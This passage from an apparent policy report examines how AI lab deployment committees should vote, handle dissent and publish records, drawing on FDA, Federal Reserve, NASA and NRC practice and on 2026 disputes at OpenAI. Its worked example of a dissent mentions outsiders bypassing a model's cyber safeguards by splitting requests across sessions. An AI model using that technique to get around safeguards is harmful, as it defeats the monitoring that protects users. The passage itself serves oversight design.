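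This argument justifies giving a lab's chair extra power only if the chair has better information than the rest of the committee. If everyone reads the same reports and can question the same testers, the argument is much weaker. The model also assumes that the chair wants exactly what the other members want, which is doubtful when the chair answers to the executive who wants the launch. The best reason for a lab to have a strong chair is therefore the practical one that somebody has to decide when the evidence is complete enough for a vote. The chair can do this without also having the power to decide whether to launch.

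### Who should speak first

In the earlier example of herding, members followed the first speakers because they trusted those speakers' judgment. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, in *Information aggregation in debate* (2001), studied experts who follow others to protect their reputations. In their model, experts of differing ability each have private evidence about which of two answers is right. They speak publicly in turn and want to look well informed once the truth comes out. An expert whose evidence contradicts a strong consensus would probably look wrong if they reported it, so they repeat the consensus, and listeners learn nothing from them.

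Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that the old advice to have juniors speak first is not always right. The advice seems to have support because it takes a stronger consensus to silence a more able expert. In an example calculated for this report, three junior members are each right 70% of the time and a senior member is right 80% of the time. Their errors are independent, a model is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and undecided members state what their own evidence suggests.

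| Order | Decision correct |
|---|---|
| Senior, then three juniors | 80.0% |
| Three juniors, then senior | 82.6% |
| Junior, senior, two juniors | 84.7% |
| All at once, senior breaks ties | 84.7% |

If the senior speaks first, the juniors all go along, and the committee is only as good as the senior alone. If the juniors speak first and the first two agree, the odds are 5.4 to 1 that they are right. The senior's own evidence gives odds of only 4 to 1, so the senior follows them, and so does the third junior. But the senior and the third junior may both have had evidence for the other side, which together would have outweighed the first two juniors' evidence had they shared it. Having the senior speak second prevents this. If the senior agrees with the first junior, the other two could not have changed the result. If the senior disagrees, the question stays open enough for the others to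 give their own views.

The best order depends on how able each member is, which a lab rarely knows. Voting at the same time works as well as the best order here, and the lab needs to know only who should break a tie.

Order can also matter because each objection makes the next one harder to make. Riboni and Ruge-Murcia cite a former Fed governor, Laurence Meyer, who wrote that the committee had only two "dissent seats", which members could fill as they voted in alphabetical order. Gerlach-Kristen's *The Role of the Chairman* (2008) similarly describes a Fed chair who seeks a clear majority because a larger number of dissents could damage the committee's credibility. If there are only two seats, a third member with equally good reasons to object will vote with the chair.

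### What happened when FDA advisers voted at the same time

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks panels of outside experts for advice on its hardest decisions about new drugs and medical devices. Until the summer of 2007, a panel's chair called on members one by one around the table to announce and explain their votes. From 1 August 2007, members voted at the same time by pressing electronic buttons, and gave their names, votes and reasons only after the count.

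In *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (2019), Newham and Midjord used the change to estimate how often members had copied one another. About half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but only 9% of sequential votes were copied. This was presumably because earlier votes often agreed with a member's own view or were too mixed to follow. Members appointed for a single meeting were more likely to copy than standing members.

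Philippe Urfalino and Pascaline Costa found in 2015 that unanimous votes became less common after the change. In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou examined 563 meetings from 1999 to 2016 and found that the share of unanimous votes fell from 45% to 26%, or to about 32% after adjusting for differences between the meetings. They argue that this happened mainly because members who knew they wouldn't see anyone else's vote had to find out beforehand what the others thought, rather than because members could no longer copy each other. After the change, discussions covered a wider range of topics, quieter members spoke more, and the share of questions that members put to one another rose from 8.0% to 9.9%. The wider range of topics accounted for about half of the fall in unanimity. The rest of the fall was statistically indistinguishable from zero,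 but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out copying.

The panels also seem to have made fewer mistakes. Of the drugs that a panel recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness fell from 6 in 70 to 5 in 145. Among drugs approved without the FDA's strongest warning label, the share that later needed one fell from 14 in 43 to 6 in 68. The panels recommended 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it, so the improvement didn't come from stricter panels.

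This is the best evidence available on how a real safety committee should vote, but the lack of a comparison group is a serious weakness. Every panel changed on the same day, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Newer drugs had also been on the market for less time. After Chan and Markou adjusted for that, the fall in later warnings was still clear, but the fall in withdrawals was no longer statistically significant.

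Whoever speaks first in the discussion still has influence when everyone votes at the same time. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* looked at divided votes on one panel for heart and circulatory devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats made them speak later were more often in the minority, even in meetings where everyone voted at once. This may be because early speakers persuade colleagues and so become the majority, while later speakers address people who have already decided.

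### Changing the chair's role at a lab

An FDA panel resembles a lab's deployment committee more than an interest-rate committee does, because it judges a product's safety and only advises. The FDA followed 97% of its panels' unanimous recommendations and 82% of those with a split vote. If a chief executive reacts to unanimity in the same way, a chair who discourages the last two objections can change the executive's decision without changing the committee's recommendation.

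The damage is worse when several members copy the chair, and a quota then offers much less protection than it appears to. Take the earlier committee of nine, in which each member is right 80% of the time and a release needs six votes. If everyone votes independently, it releases 0.3% of unsafe models. By this report's calculation, that share rises to 2% if two members always vote with the chair, and to 12% if four do. With four copying, the committee also holds back 20% of safe models, compared with 8.6% under independent voting.

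At OpenAI the chair owes the position to the chief executive, who makes the final decision, so the chair may also be deferring to the chief executive. Members who follow the chair would then be following the chief executive's guess about the model, which is the judgment they are there to improve.

Sealed first votes are the easiest remedy to adopt and have the best evidence behind them. As with the sealed estimates recommended earlier, members should exchange facts first, and nobody, including the chair, should give a verdict before the vote. Chan and Markou quote a rule from Urfalino and Costa's work, which is to share information but suppress the sharing of judgments. Sealing the votes prevents members from copying a verdict and, if none has leaked, from anchoring on one. It does much less to stop them from going along with the chair if the chair later sees how each member voted. FDA advisers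 also had their votes revealed, but they didn't work for the FDA. Chan and Markou acknowledge that members of permanent internal committees may vote strategically, though they suspect that a better voting procedure could be even more valuable there because members risk more by disagreeing. To reduce that risk, someone outside management, such as the board's secretary, could collect the votes and send the count to the chief executive and the board before the chair reports.

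A chair who speaks last gives members less to anchor on and fewer hints about what to say. The evidence is weaker, because it rests mainly on the finding that members took positions closer to Burns's when he spoke early. Speaking last is a disadvantage when the chair knows something the others don't, as the example with three juniors shows. The chair should therefore report any facts at the start, like everyone else, and give a verdict last. This achieves little if the whole company already knows what the chair wants.

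A lab can reduce that problem by choosing a chair other than the person responsible for the product, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. Excluding that person from the meeting altogether might narrow the discussion. On the FDA panels, members with larger declared conflicts of interest were associated with wider discussions, possibly because they knew the field best. The person responsible for the product should therefore attend to answer questions, but should not chair the meeting or vote.

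Of these changes, only longer or better protected terms are aimed at compliance itself. A member who can't lose the seat for three years has less to fear from voting to hold a model next month. The FDA's standing members copied others less than its temporary ones did, though they may have been more experienced. Longer terms may have only a limited effect, since the Fed's governors have 14-year terms and its dissenters still seem to lose influence. A lab's employees also depend on the company for pay, promotion and interesting work, which a fixed committee term doesn't protect. Protection would have to cover these too, for example by requiring the board's approval before the company dismisses a member or moves them to another job.

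## Dissent and how to record it

A committee member whose job is safe can disagree without fear of losing it, but still has to choose how. Asking a question in a meeting, voting to hold a deployment and complaining to a regulator are addressed to different people and require different responses.

### Five ways to disagree

Suppose a committee is about to release a coding model, and one member thinks the monitoring system will miss attacks spread over several sessions.

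| Form | What the member does | Purpose | Who should respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt in discussion | Asks whether anyone tested such attacks | To get the question examined before the vote | Whoever ran the tests |
| Vote against | Votes to hold | To count against the quota | The chair, by counting it |
| Written dissent | Explains the objection after losing the vote | To tell the decision-maker and later readers why the member disagreed | The chief executive |
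| Appeal | Asks the board to reverse the release | To change the decision | The board |
| Report of wrongdoing | Reports that someone deleted a failed test | To start an investigation | Someone independent of the accused |

Labs have done more to develop misconduct hotlines than routes for dissents or appeals, but most disagreements about a release involve no wrongdoing. An investigator who hears that a release was unwise will ask whether anyone broke a rule and, if nobody did, will close the case, even if the model is dangerous. If members must allege misconduct to get a hearing, they will also make opponents of colleagues who merely read the evidence differently. A lab therefore needs a route for dissents and appeals as well as a hotline.

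### What a dissent tells other people

A dissent is evidence that the committee is wrong if members dissent more often when it is wrong than when it is right. If a member privately objects to 80% of unsafe models and 20% of safe ones, and always votes honestly, each vote shifts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of four, as in the earlier examples.

Now suppose the member suppresses half of these objections at random, to avoid a reputation as a troublemaker. An objection that reaches the record still shifts the odds by a factor of four, but a vote for release now shifts them by a factor of only 1.5, because it often comes from someone with doubts. If all nine members of a committee do this and err independently, a unanimous vote turns prior odds of 9 to 1 into about 350 to 1, instead of more than two million to one.

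Members who dissent for show make objections less believable, just as pressure to conform makes approvals less believable. If a member votes to hold 30% of the time whatever the evidence, and votes honestly the rest of the time, their vote to hold raises the odds that holding is right by a factor of only about two. Their vote for release is still as strong evidence as an honest member's.

The Bank of England's votes offer good evidence that real dissents carry information. In *Is the MPC's Voting Record Informative about Future UK Monetary Policy?*, Petra Gerlach-Kristen (2004) compared the average interest rate members voted for with the rate the committee set. If six members vote for 4% and three for 4.25%, the average is about 0.08 percentage points above the decision. Such gaps helped predict later rate changes, even after she allowed for what financial markets expected.

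This shows that the majority tended to move towards the minority, but not that the minority was right. Members' views change slowly and the economy often keeps moving in one direction, so dissenters may just have reacted sooner. A lab could run a similar check on its own records by counting how often it restricted a model or added a safeguard after some members had voted to hold.

Dissents on the Federal Reserve's committee are harder to interpret because they partly reflect the dissenter's job and known leanings. Daniel Thornton and David Wheelock compiled the record from 1936 to 2013 in *Making Sense of Dissents* (2014). Regional Reserve Bank presidents who dissented mostly wanted tighter policy, while dissenting governors more often wanted easier policy. From the mid-1990s the presidents cast nearly all the dissents. Readers therefore learn more from a dissent by someone they didn't expect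 to dissent.

In July 2025 two Federal Reserve governors, Christopher Waller and Michelle Bowman, voted for a rate cut when the majority left rates unchanged. Two governors had not dissented together since 1993. President Trump, who had appointed both to the board, was demanding cuts and would soon choose the next chair, so observers had reason to suspect their motives. But two days after the meeting, new figures showed a much weaker job market, and in September the committee cut rates. Because Waller and Bowman had published their reasons, readers could check their arguments against the data, whatever they thought of their motives.

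Stephen Miran, who joined the board that September while on leave from a White House post, voted for a larger cut at all three remaining meetings of the year. Readers learned little new from his second and third dissents. In December two Reserve Bank presidents, Jeffrey Schmid and Austan Goolsbee, also dissented, but because they wanted no cut. In January 2026, when the committee left rates unchanged, Miran and Waller voted for a cut. A count of dissents alone would not show that Miran was repeating an earlier objection or that members dissented in opposite directions.

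A low count of dissents is just as ambiguous. If a committee has only two "dissent seats", as a former Fed governor described, a third objector stays silent. But many central banks, corporate boards and scientific panels work by building consensus, as the columnist Levin (2025) points out in *Fed Dissent Is Tame Compared With What's to Come*, and he argues that voting on individual preferences doesn't suit every decision. On a committee that works by consensus, a member who wins a stricter safeguard during the discussion has no reason to dissent afterwards. Members may also hold back only their weaker doubts, in which case the few dissents they record are stronger evidence than usual.

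### NASA's formal dissent

Engineers objected before both of NASA's space shuttle disasters, each of which killed seven astronauts. The day before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, advised against launching below 53°F because cold could stop the rockets' rubber seals from working. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it over their engineers' objections. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the dispute.

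In 2003 a piece of foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but managers cancelled the requests, partly because they had not come through the official channel. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote the strongest objection, an email warning of potentially grave hazards, but never sent it to the managers. Challenger's engineers, by contrast, had stated their objection clearly, but it never reached the people who decided.

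After Columbia, NASA gave its engineering and safety experts a line of authority separate from project managers, and it wrote down a process for what it now calls formal dissent. NASA's rules recognise three responses to a decision: agreeing, disagreeing but supporting it, and disagreeing strongly enough to want higher management to review it. The third sets off these steps:

1. The employee asks for the disagreement to go through the process.
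2. The two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, followed by each side's position, reasons and recommendation.
3. Both sides confirm that the document is fair, and present it together to the next level of management.
4. The manager at that level decides and explains the decision in a memo, which goes to the dissenter and into the project's records.
5. A dissenter who still disagrees can appeal level by level, up to NASA's administrator.

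The joint document is the part most worth copying. Because both sides write it, the winning side can't be the only one to describe the dispute, as Thiokol's managers were in 1986. Writing it also often shows the two sides that they disagree about less than they thought.

In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the next shuttle launch because more foam might break off. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections in the launch paperwork but chose not to appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Griffin therefore knew who disagreed and why, and the objectors had made clear that they were worried about losing the shuttle but not the crew. The shuttle's safe return doesn't prove that the objection was wrong.

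A written dissent process did not prevent conflict over Starliner, the Boeing capsule whose thrusters failed in June 2024 as it carried two astronauts to the space station. NASA's investigation, published in February 2026, blamed leadership and culture as well as hardware. It found that arguments about how to bring the crew home had led to unprofessional conduct. Staff told investigators about shouting in meetings, and some felt that managers dismissed input that did not fit the outcome they wanted. NASA eventually chose the cautious option and sent the capsule back empty, although Boeing still had confidence in it. But a formal dissent comes after a decision, so it does little for people whose managers stopped listening to them earlier.

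### Differing opinions at the nuclear regulator

At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, employees who disagree with a draft document can file a "non-concurrence", and the manager responsible must respond in writing before signing the document. Employees who disagree with a position the agency has already adopted can submit a "differing professional opinion".

An NRC employee who disagrees with an agency position first tries to settle the matter informally, then states in writing what the position is, why it is wrong and what could follow from the error. Managers appoint a small panel of people who were not involved in the decision, including one from a list the employee proposes. The panel interviews the employee, studies the issue and reports to a senior manager, who makes a decision and explains it. The employee can appeal to the agency's head of operations and can ask the NRC to make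 the file public once the case is closed.

Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used both procedures. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown that safety equipment could survive shaking from newly found earthquake faults. The panel disagreed, and in 2014 the agency rejected his appeal, but Peck did receive a reasoned answer from people who had not made the original decision. OpenAI's Appendix B does not guarantee a similar answer to members of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

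The full NRC procedure can take months, which is too slow for a release. The non-concurrence is the better model before a release because the objection gets a reply before anyone signs. A lab could keep the full procedure, with its panel, for disputes about standing policy, such as whether a type of test is good enough to rely on.

### Whether people use these channels

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has thousands of employees but usually receives only a handful of differing professional opinions a year. Staff may seldom disagree with the agency on anything serious, they may settle most disputes informally, or they may be afraid to file. An internal NRC study in 2018 found that some employees who had used the formal procedures believed it had hurt their careers, which gives some support to the last explanation.

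People keep quiet in ordinary companies too. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. In this small sample, common reasons for silence included fear of a bad reputation and the belief that speaking up would change nothing. A ban on retaliation addresses only some of the first reason and none of the second, which is why requiring a reply to dissent is important.

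There is less evidence on AI labs. AIWI, which campaigns for whistleblowers in AI, says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' policies. A campaign group has an interest in finding this, but a lab could easily test it. After each release decision, someone outside management could survey committee members anonymously about whether they had concerns they did not record. If several say yes but the file contains no dissents, the lab should treat that as a warning.

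### The labs' channels and California's law

Anthropic's published channel takes reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to AIWI, it is explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, and Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies it had not published. Anthropic set up the channel for employees and board members, though outside research partners and evaluators also seem able to use it. They can report anonymously through a service called NAVEX.

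Under the versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy in force during 2025, employees' reports of possible noncompliance went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also took part in release decisions. Complaints about that officer could go to the board. This channel suits an employee who thinks Anthropic skipped a required test, but not one who thinks it ran every test and still accepted too much risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets rules for outside review of the company's risk reports. Outside reviewers can assess the quality of a judgment, but they can't take up an employee's objection unless they hear about it.

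OpenAI comes closer to making the necessary distinction. Its Raising Concerns Policy separates AI safety concerns from potential misconduct and describes how the company handles each. Employees can use an anonymous hotline, introduced in April 2024. The company prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies, including the California attorney general. After OpenAI expanded the policy, AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies. AIWI is a fairly demanding reader, having criticised the 2024 version with a group of experts and sent OpenAI their findings.

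California's SB 53 makes some protection compulsory. It covers employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which should include many members of a deployment committee. A lab may not retaliate against them for disclosing information to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public resulting from a catastrophic risk, or that the lab has violated the act.

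Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report disclosures to their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a protected disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the lab must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

These terms strongly protect an employee who has found a concealed danger. They may not protect a committee member who puts the risk at 2% when the chief executive accepts only 1%, because a court might not see that as reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger. The monthly updates are also too slow for a launch that is days away. A lab's own rules should therefore state that a vote to hold, a written dissent or an appeal can never count against the member, whether or not the law protects it.

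### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that OpenAI said they had violated its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Nolan also cited a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

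A week later Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the company's Mission Advisory Council. The letter described three quite different cases. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable to monitors, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and asked OpenAI to end the access when it was no longer needed. Wang later opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

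All three believed they had acted within the company's norms. They denied leaking to the press, and wrote that rumours about a board-level memo concerned an allegation nobody had put to them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI had given the manner of communicating with METR as the reason for dismissal but had provided no details. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

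OpenAI rejected this and called the matter a breach of trust. ABC News quoted its statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the company's claim that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies". OpenAI did not publish the investigation's findings.

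Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both may be partly true. OpenAI's written rules on confidential information may have been clear while its staff worked more loosely with outside investigators. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it went on. By their own account, none of them lost a job after voting against a release or filing a dissent, so the case is not direct evidence that OpenAI punishes either.

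Leaving the three dismissals unexplained may still discourage dissent, because employees have to guess at the reasons and the safest response is to say less. Korbak and colleagues described this effect among their former colleagues, though they are not neutral witnesses. A company may have legal reasons not to publish details of a dismissal, but it could still set out, as they asked, how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but it had not done so by November, when it began to host assessors from METR and other organisations.

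The law probably would not have protected them. Nolan reported that, according to Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, California protects employees who disclose information to the government or inside their company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thought the law probably should not cover such disclosures, and did not judge whether OpenAI had acted rightly. METR is a private organisation even when a lab invites it in. A lab that hosts outside assessors should therefore state in writing which committee members may talk to them and about what, and that doing so in good faith is part of the job.

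### Resignations and the Preparedness team

On 3 October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, announced in *The Atlantic* that he had quit. He had spent three and a half years at the company and written the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported his argument that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and that this was becoming more dangerous as its models improved.

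Robinson wanted labs to copy nuclear plants' layers of backup and slow planning, so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

Resigning is a personal sacrifice, which is a reason to take it seriously. But Robinson's main complaint was about the company's culture, and a reader can't check that against the outcome of a particular release. Dated objections to some of those 12 launches would be much easier to learn from. Whether Robinson or anyone else filed such objections is not public.

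Anthropic faced a similar warning in September, when a researcher resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". This time, key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that labs may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). It is a good sign that employees evidently felt able to agree with a critic under their own names, although staff may find it easier to express general alarm about the industry than to object to their own employer's next launch.

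The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team concerns who would be in a position to object. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, which OpenAI denies. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (The Next Web, 2026) shows that the two sides agree on much of the arrangement. Different senior staff are now responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the leaders for these areas and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The team's former leader, Dylan Scandinaro, now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

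The Next Web fairly argues that the change puts risk analysis next to the engineers who build the systems, whereas warnings can get stuck in a central team. But fewer people may then see how risks combine, for example when moderate cyber skill and moderate autonomy are dangerous only together. The July reorganisation also put one OpenAI executive in charge of both research and safety, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Dissent raised through the ordinary hierarchy will therefore reach someone who is also responsible for research progress. NASA separated those two reporting lines after the Columbia accident, and a lab that joins them should at least let a dissenter go straight to the board.

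### What a dissent record should contain

A useful dissent record fits on one page and has five parts. The example uses the coding model from the start of this section, with invented details.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Within 60 days of release, outsiders will get past the cyber safeguards by splitting a request across sessions |
| Probability | 30% for the claim, and 3% that the model is unsafe to release as proposed |
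| Evidence that would change it | No success in 3,000 split-session attempts by testers who did not build the safeguard |
| Required reply | From the chief executive, in writing, before the release |
| Date for review | 60 days after release, or at the first confirmed attack of this kind |

The claim in a dissent should be narrow enough for a later reader to judge true or false. "The safeguards are immature" is too vague. The dissenter should also state whether they believe the objection or were assigned to argue it as devil's advocate, since only a real belief is evidence about the model.

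The lab can check the first probability within weeks, and after a few years it can compare many such forecasts with what happened. It can use the second to tell whether the disagreement is about facts or values. If the chief executive also puts the risk at 3% and wants to release anyway, more testing won't settle the argument, and the board should decide whether 3% is acceptable.

Naming the evidence in advance stops the dissenter from continually demanding new tests and the lab from answering with a test that is too small. If 200 attempts all fail, for instance, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence. An attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. After 3,000 failed attempts, the highest plausible rate is 0.1%, and the attacker's chance falls to about 10%. The lab and the dissenter can argue about whether 10%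 is low enough before anyone has seen a result.

In the reply, the chief executive should state which part of the claim they reject and give their own probability. The reply should go to the dissenter and the board, so that the board learns of the dispute while it can still act. If a launch is too urgent to wait for a one-page answer, the chief executive should have to record that too.

On the review date, someone other than the dissenter and the chief executive should compare the recorded dissent with what happened. The reviewer should check whether the dissenter's narrow claim came true, whether the lab ran the test the dissenter named, and whether the safeguard needs to change before the committee considers the next model. The reviewer should not treat an uneventful launch as a refutation, because it is weak evidence about rare disasters.

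## Whether to publish votes and minutes

A written dissent goes to the chief executive and the board, but people outside the company also bear the risk of a bad release. They now learn what the lab decided and almost nothing about how it decided. Publishing votes and minutes would let them judge the committee, but it would also change how members behave in meetings, sometimes for the worse.

### What to publish, when and to whom

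A lab that wants to be more open could publish the votes, the reasons or a full transcript, with or without members' names. It could publish on the day of the release or years later, or show the record only to its board or a regulator. Central banks have chosen quite different combinations of these options.

| Central bank | Votes | Reasons | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Reserve | Named, at once | Minutes after three weeks | After five years |
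| Bank of England | Named, at once | Minutes at once, with a statement from each member since 2025 | In part, after eight years |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | Count without names, at once, since 2025 | Minutes after two weeks | None |
| European Central Bank | None | Summary after about four weeks | None, but full minutes after 30 years |

If a committee publishes its vote count, outsiders can see whether it was divided, and if it publishes names with the votes, they can judge individual members. Publishing the reasons lets outsiders test the argument, but they need a transcript to see who changed whose mind.

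### How an audience changes behaviour

Economists who study publicity usually start from members' careers. A member's next job depends on how able other people think the member is, and they can judge only what they see. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) describes one consequence as discipline, meaning that members prepare more because outsiders can tell who has done the work. Publicity may therefore discourage members from leaving the long reports to their colleagues. Warsh quotes Sibert's advice that central banks should publish individual votes.

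An audience can also make members hide what they think. In a 2007 model by Bauke Visser and Otto Swank, members discuss a decision without knowing their own ability. Able people tend to reach the same correct answer, so outsiders take disagreement as a sign that members are less able. Suppose, with invented figures, that two members are equally likely to be both able (each right 90% of the time) or both weak (each right 60% of the time). If their errors are independent, able members agree 82% of the time and weak ones 52%. When outsiders see the two disagree, the chance that they are able falls from 50% to 27%, so both would look better if they first settled on one position in private.

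Gilat Levy's model, also from 2007, gives the opposite result. Its committee members know their own ability but can't talk to one another. An able member with strong evidence will sometimes vote against what everyone expects, so an unexpected vote looks like a sign of ability. If outsiders can see individual votes, weaker members vote against expectations too often in order to look able. When everyone expects a lab to release an AI model, some members would vote to hold it partly for show.

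Which model fits depends largely on how well members know their own ability. Hansen and colleagues cite theoretical work in which experts who don't know their own ability conform, while those who know it well may exaggerate. Deployment committee members get little feedback about rare disasters, and the employer who decides their next promotion usually wants to launch, so conformity is probably the greater danger. However, a member who hopes to work for a safety organisation next might be tempted to exaggerate.

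Publicity may make members prepare better, but even a little conformity can cancel the benefit. In the earlier committee of nine, each member is right 80% of the time and a release needs six votes. If publicity makes members prepare well enough to be right 85% of the time, each would approve 15% of unsafe models instead of 20%. But if they also suppress 6% of their objections and vote to approve, the figure returns to about 20%. If they suppress a fifth of their objections, the committee releases 3.5% of unsafe models, compared with 0.3% without publicity.

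### An experiment on watched committees

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2016) studied committees whose members know their own ability and can also talk. The experiment put 132 students in Zurich into groups of three, each with two voters and an observer. The voters had to decide whether a jar was red or blue. Each voter had a one in four chance of being well informed and receiving a ball that always matched the jar. The other voters received a ball that matched it only 55% of the time. Voters knew whether they were well informed. They took a straw poll, chatted for 90 seconds and then voted. The group's decision was blue unless both voters chose red.

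The observer then estimated how likely each voter was to be well informed. The voters' pay depended only on that estimate, not on whether the group decided correctly. In some sessions the observer saw only the group's decision. In others the observer also saw the individual votes, or the votes and the whole discussion.

| What the observer saw | Chose red when the jar was blue | Chose blue when the jar was red | All errors |
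|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| Decision and votes | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| Decision, votes and discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Voters shared less when the observer could read their discussion. When the observer saw only the decision, 92% of voters told their partner how well informed they were, and hardly anyone lied. When the observer saw everything, only half told their partner, and 51% of those who claimed to be well informed were lying. Poorly informed voters also became more stubborn, because switching would have revealed how little they knew. If their partner claimed to be well informed and reported the other colour, they always switched when the discussion was secret, but only about 47% of the time when the observer could see everything.

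Publishing only the votes did nearly as much damage, which surprised Fehrler and Hughes. Their theory had predicted that voters would stay honest as long as the discussion was private, but 19% of the well-informed voters lied to their partner about the colour of their ball, apparently to stand out as the better judge. If a lab publishes named votes, even a private discussion may not stay candid.

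At first sight, the results still favour openness for a lab. If blue stands for a hold and red for a release, full publicity cut the rate of wrong releases from 28% to 16% but nearly doubled the rate of wrong holds. With prior odds of 9 to 1 that a model is safe, this trade-off is worthwhile if the harm from an unsafe release is more than about 18 times the benefit of a safe one. The earlier examples used a ratio of 99, well above that threshold.

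But the watched groups were cautious only because they shared too little information to agree on red. A secret committee can be cautious with fewer errors. Under the assumptions of Fehrler and Hughes's model, two voters who shared all their information, and kept blue whenever they were both poorly informed and disagreed, would wrongly choose red 11% of the time and wrongly keep blue 39% of the time. With full publicity, the model predicts that they would wrongly choose red just as often but wrongly keep blue 56% of the time. A lab that wants fewer unsafe releases should therefore raise its quota and let members talk freely.

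The experiment did not test the main argument for publicity, which is that it makes members prepare more, because preparation could not get a voter a better ball. Evidence on that has to come from real committees.

### The Federal Reserve in 1993

Staff at the US Federal Reserve began taping the meetings of its interest-rate committee in the 1970s to help them write the minutes. They recorded over the tapes afterwards but kept typed transcripts, which most members didn't know about until October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the chair, told Congress that publishing such records would reduce debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed still agreed within weeks to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

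Researchers can therefore read what the same people said before and after they learned the public would see it. The change also came from outside and surprised most members, so it was not a response to problems in the committee's debates.

*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) uses the episode to test whether publicity discourages disagreement. Official votes were nearly always unanimous, so the paper measures dissent by what members said. Meade had read the transcripts from 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members voiced less dissent after they learned of the transcripts.

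Changes in the economy over those years could also explain this result, because members may simply have had less to disagree about. To account for this, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so publicity should affect them more, whatever is happening in the economy. The researchers used software to sort the words of each speech into topics, and analysed two parts of the meeting separately. In the first, members present views on the economy that they have prepared over several weeks. In the second, they respond to the chair's proposal.

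The table shows how much more or less newcomers' behaviour changed than that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Fed, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of the interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear difference | −34% |
| Questions asked | No clear difference | −52% |
| Overlap with the committee's topics | −7% | +5.5% |

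In the prepared part of the meeting, newcomers brought more data and raised topics that others did not, which Hansen and colleagues interpret as discipline. When the committee turned to the decision, newcomers asked fewer questions, kept to the same topics as everyone else and used less language associated with dissent, which looks like conformity.

To compare the effects of discipline and conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured a member's influence by how much other members later talked about the topics that member had raised. Newcomers had more influence after 1993, especially on Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity.

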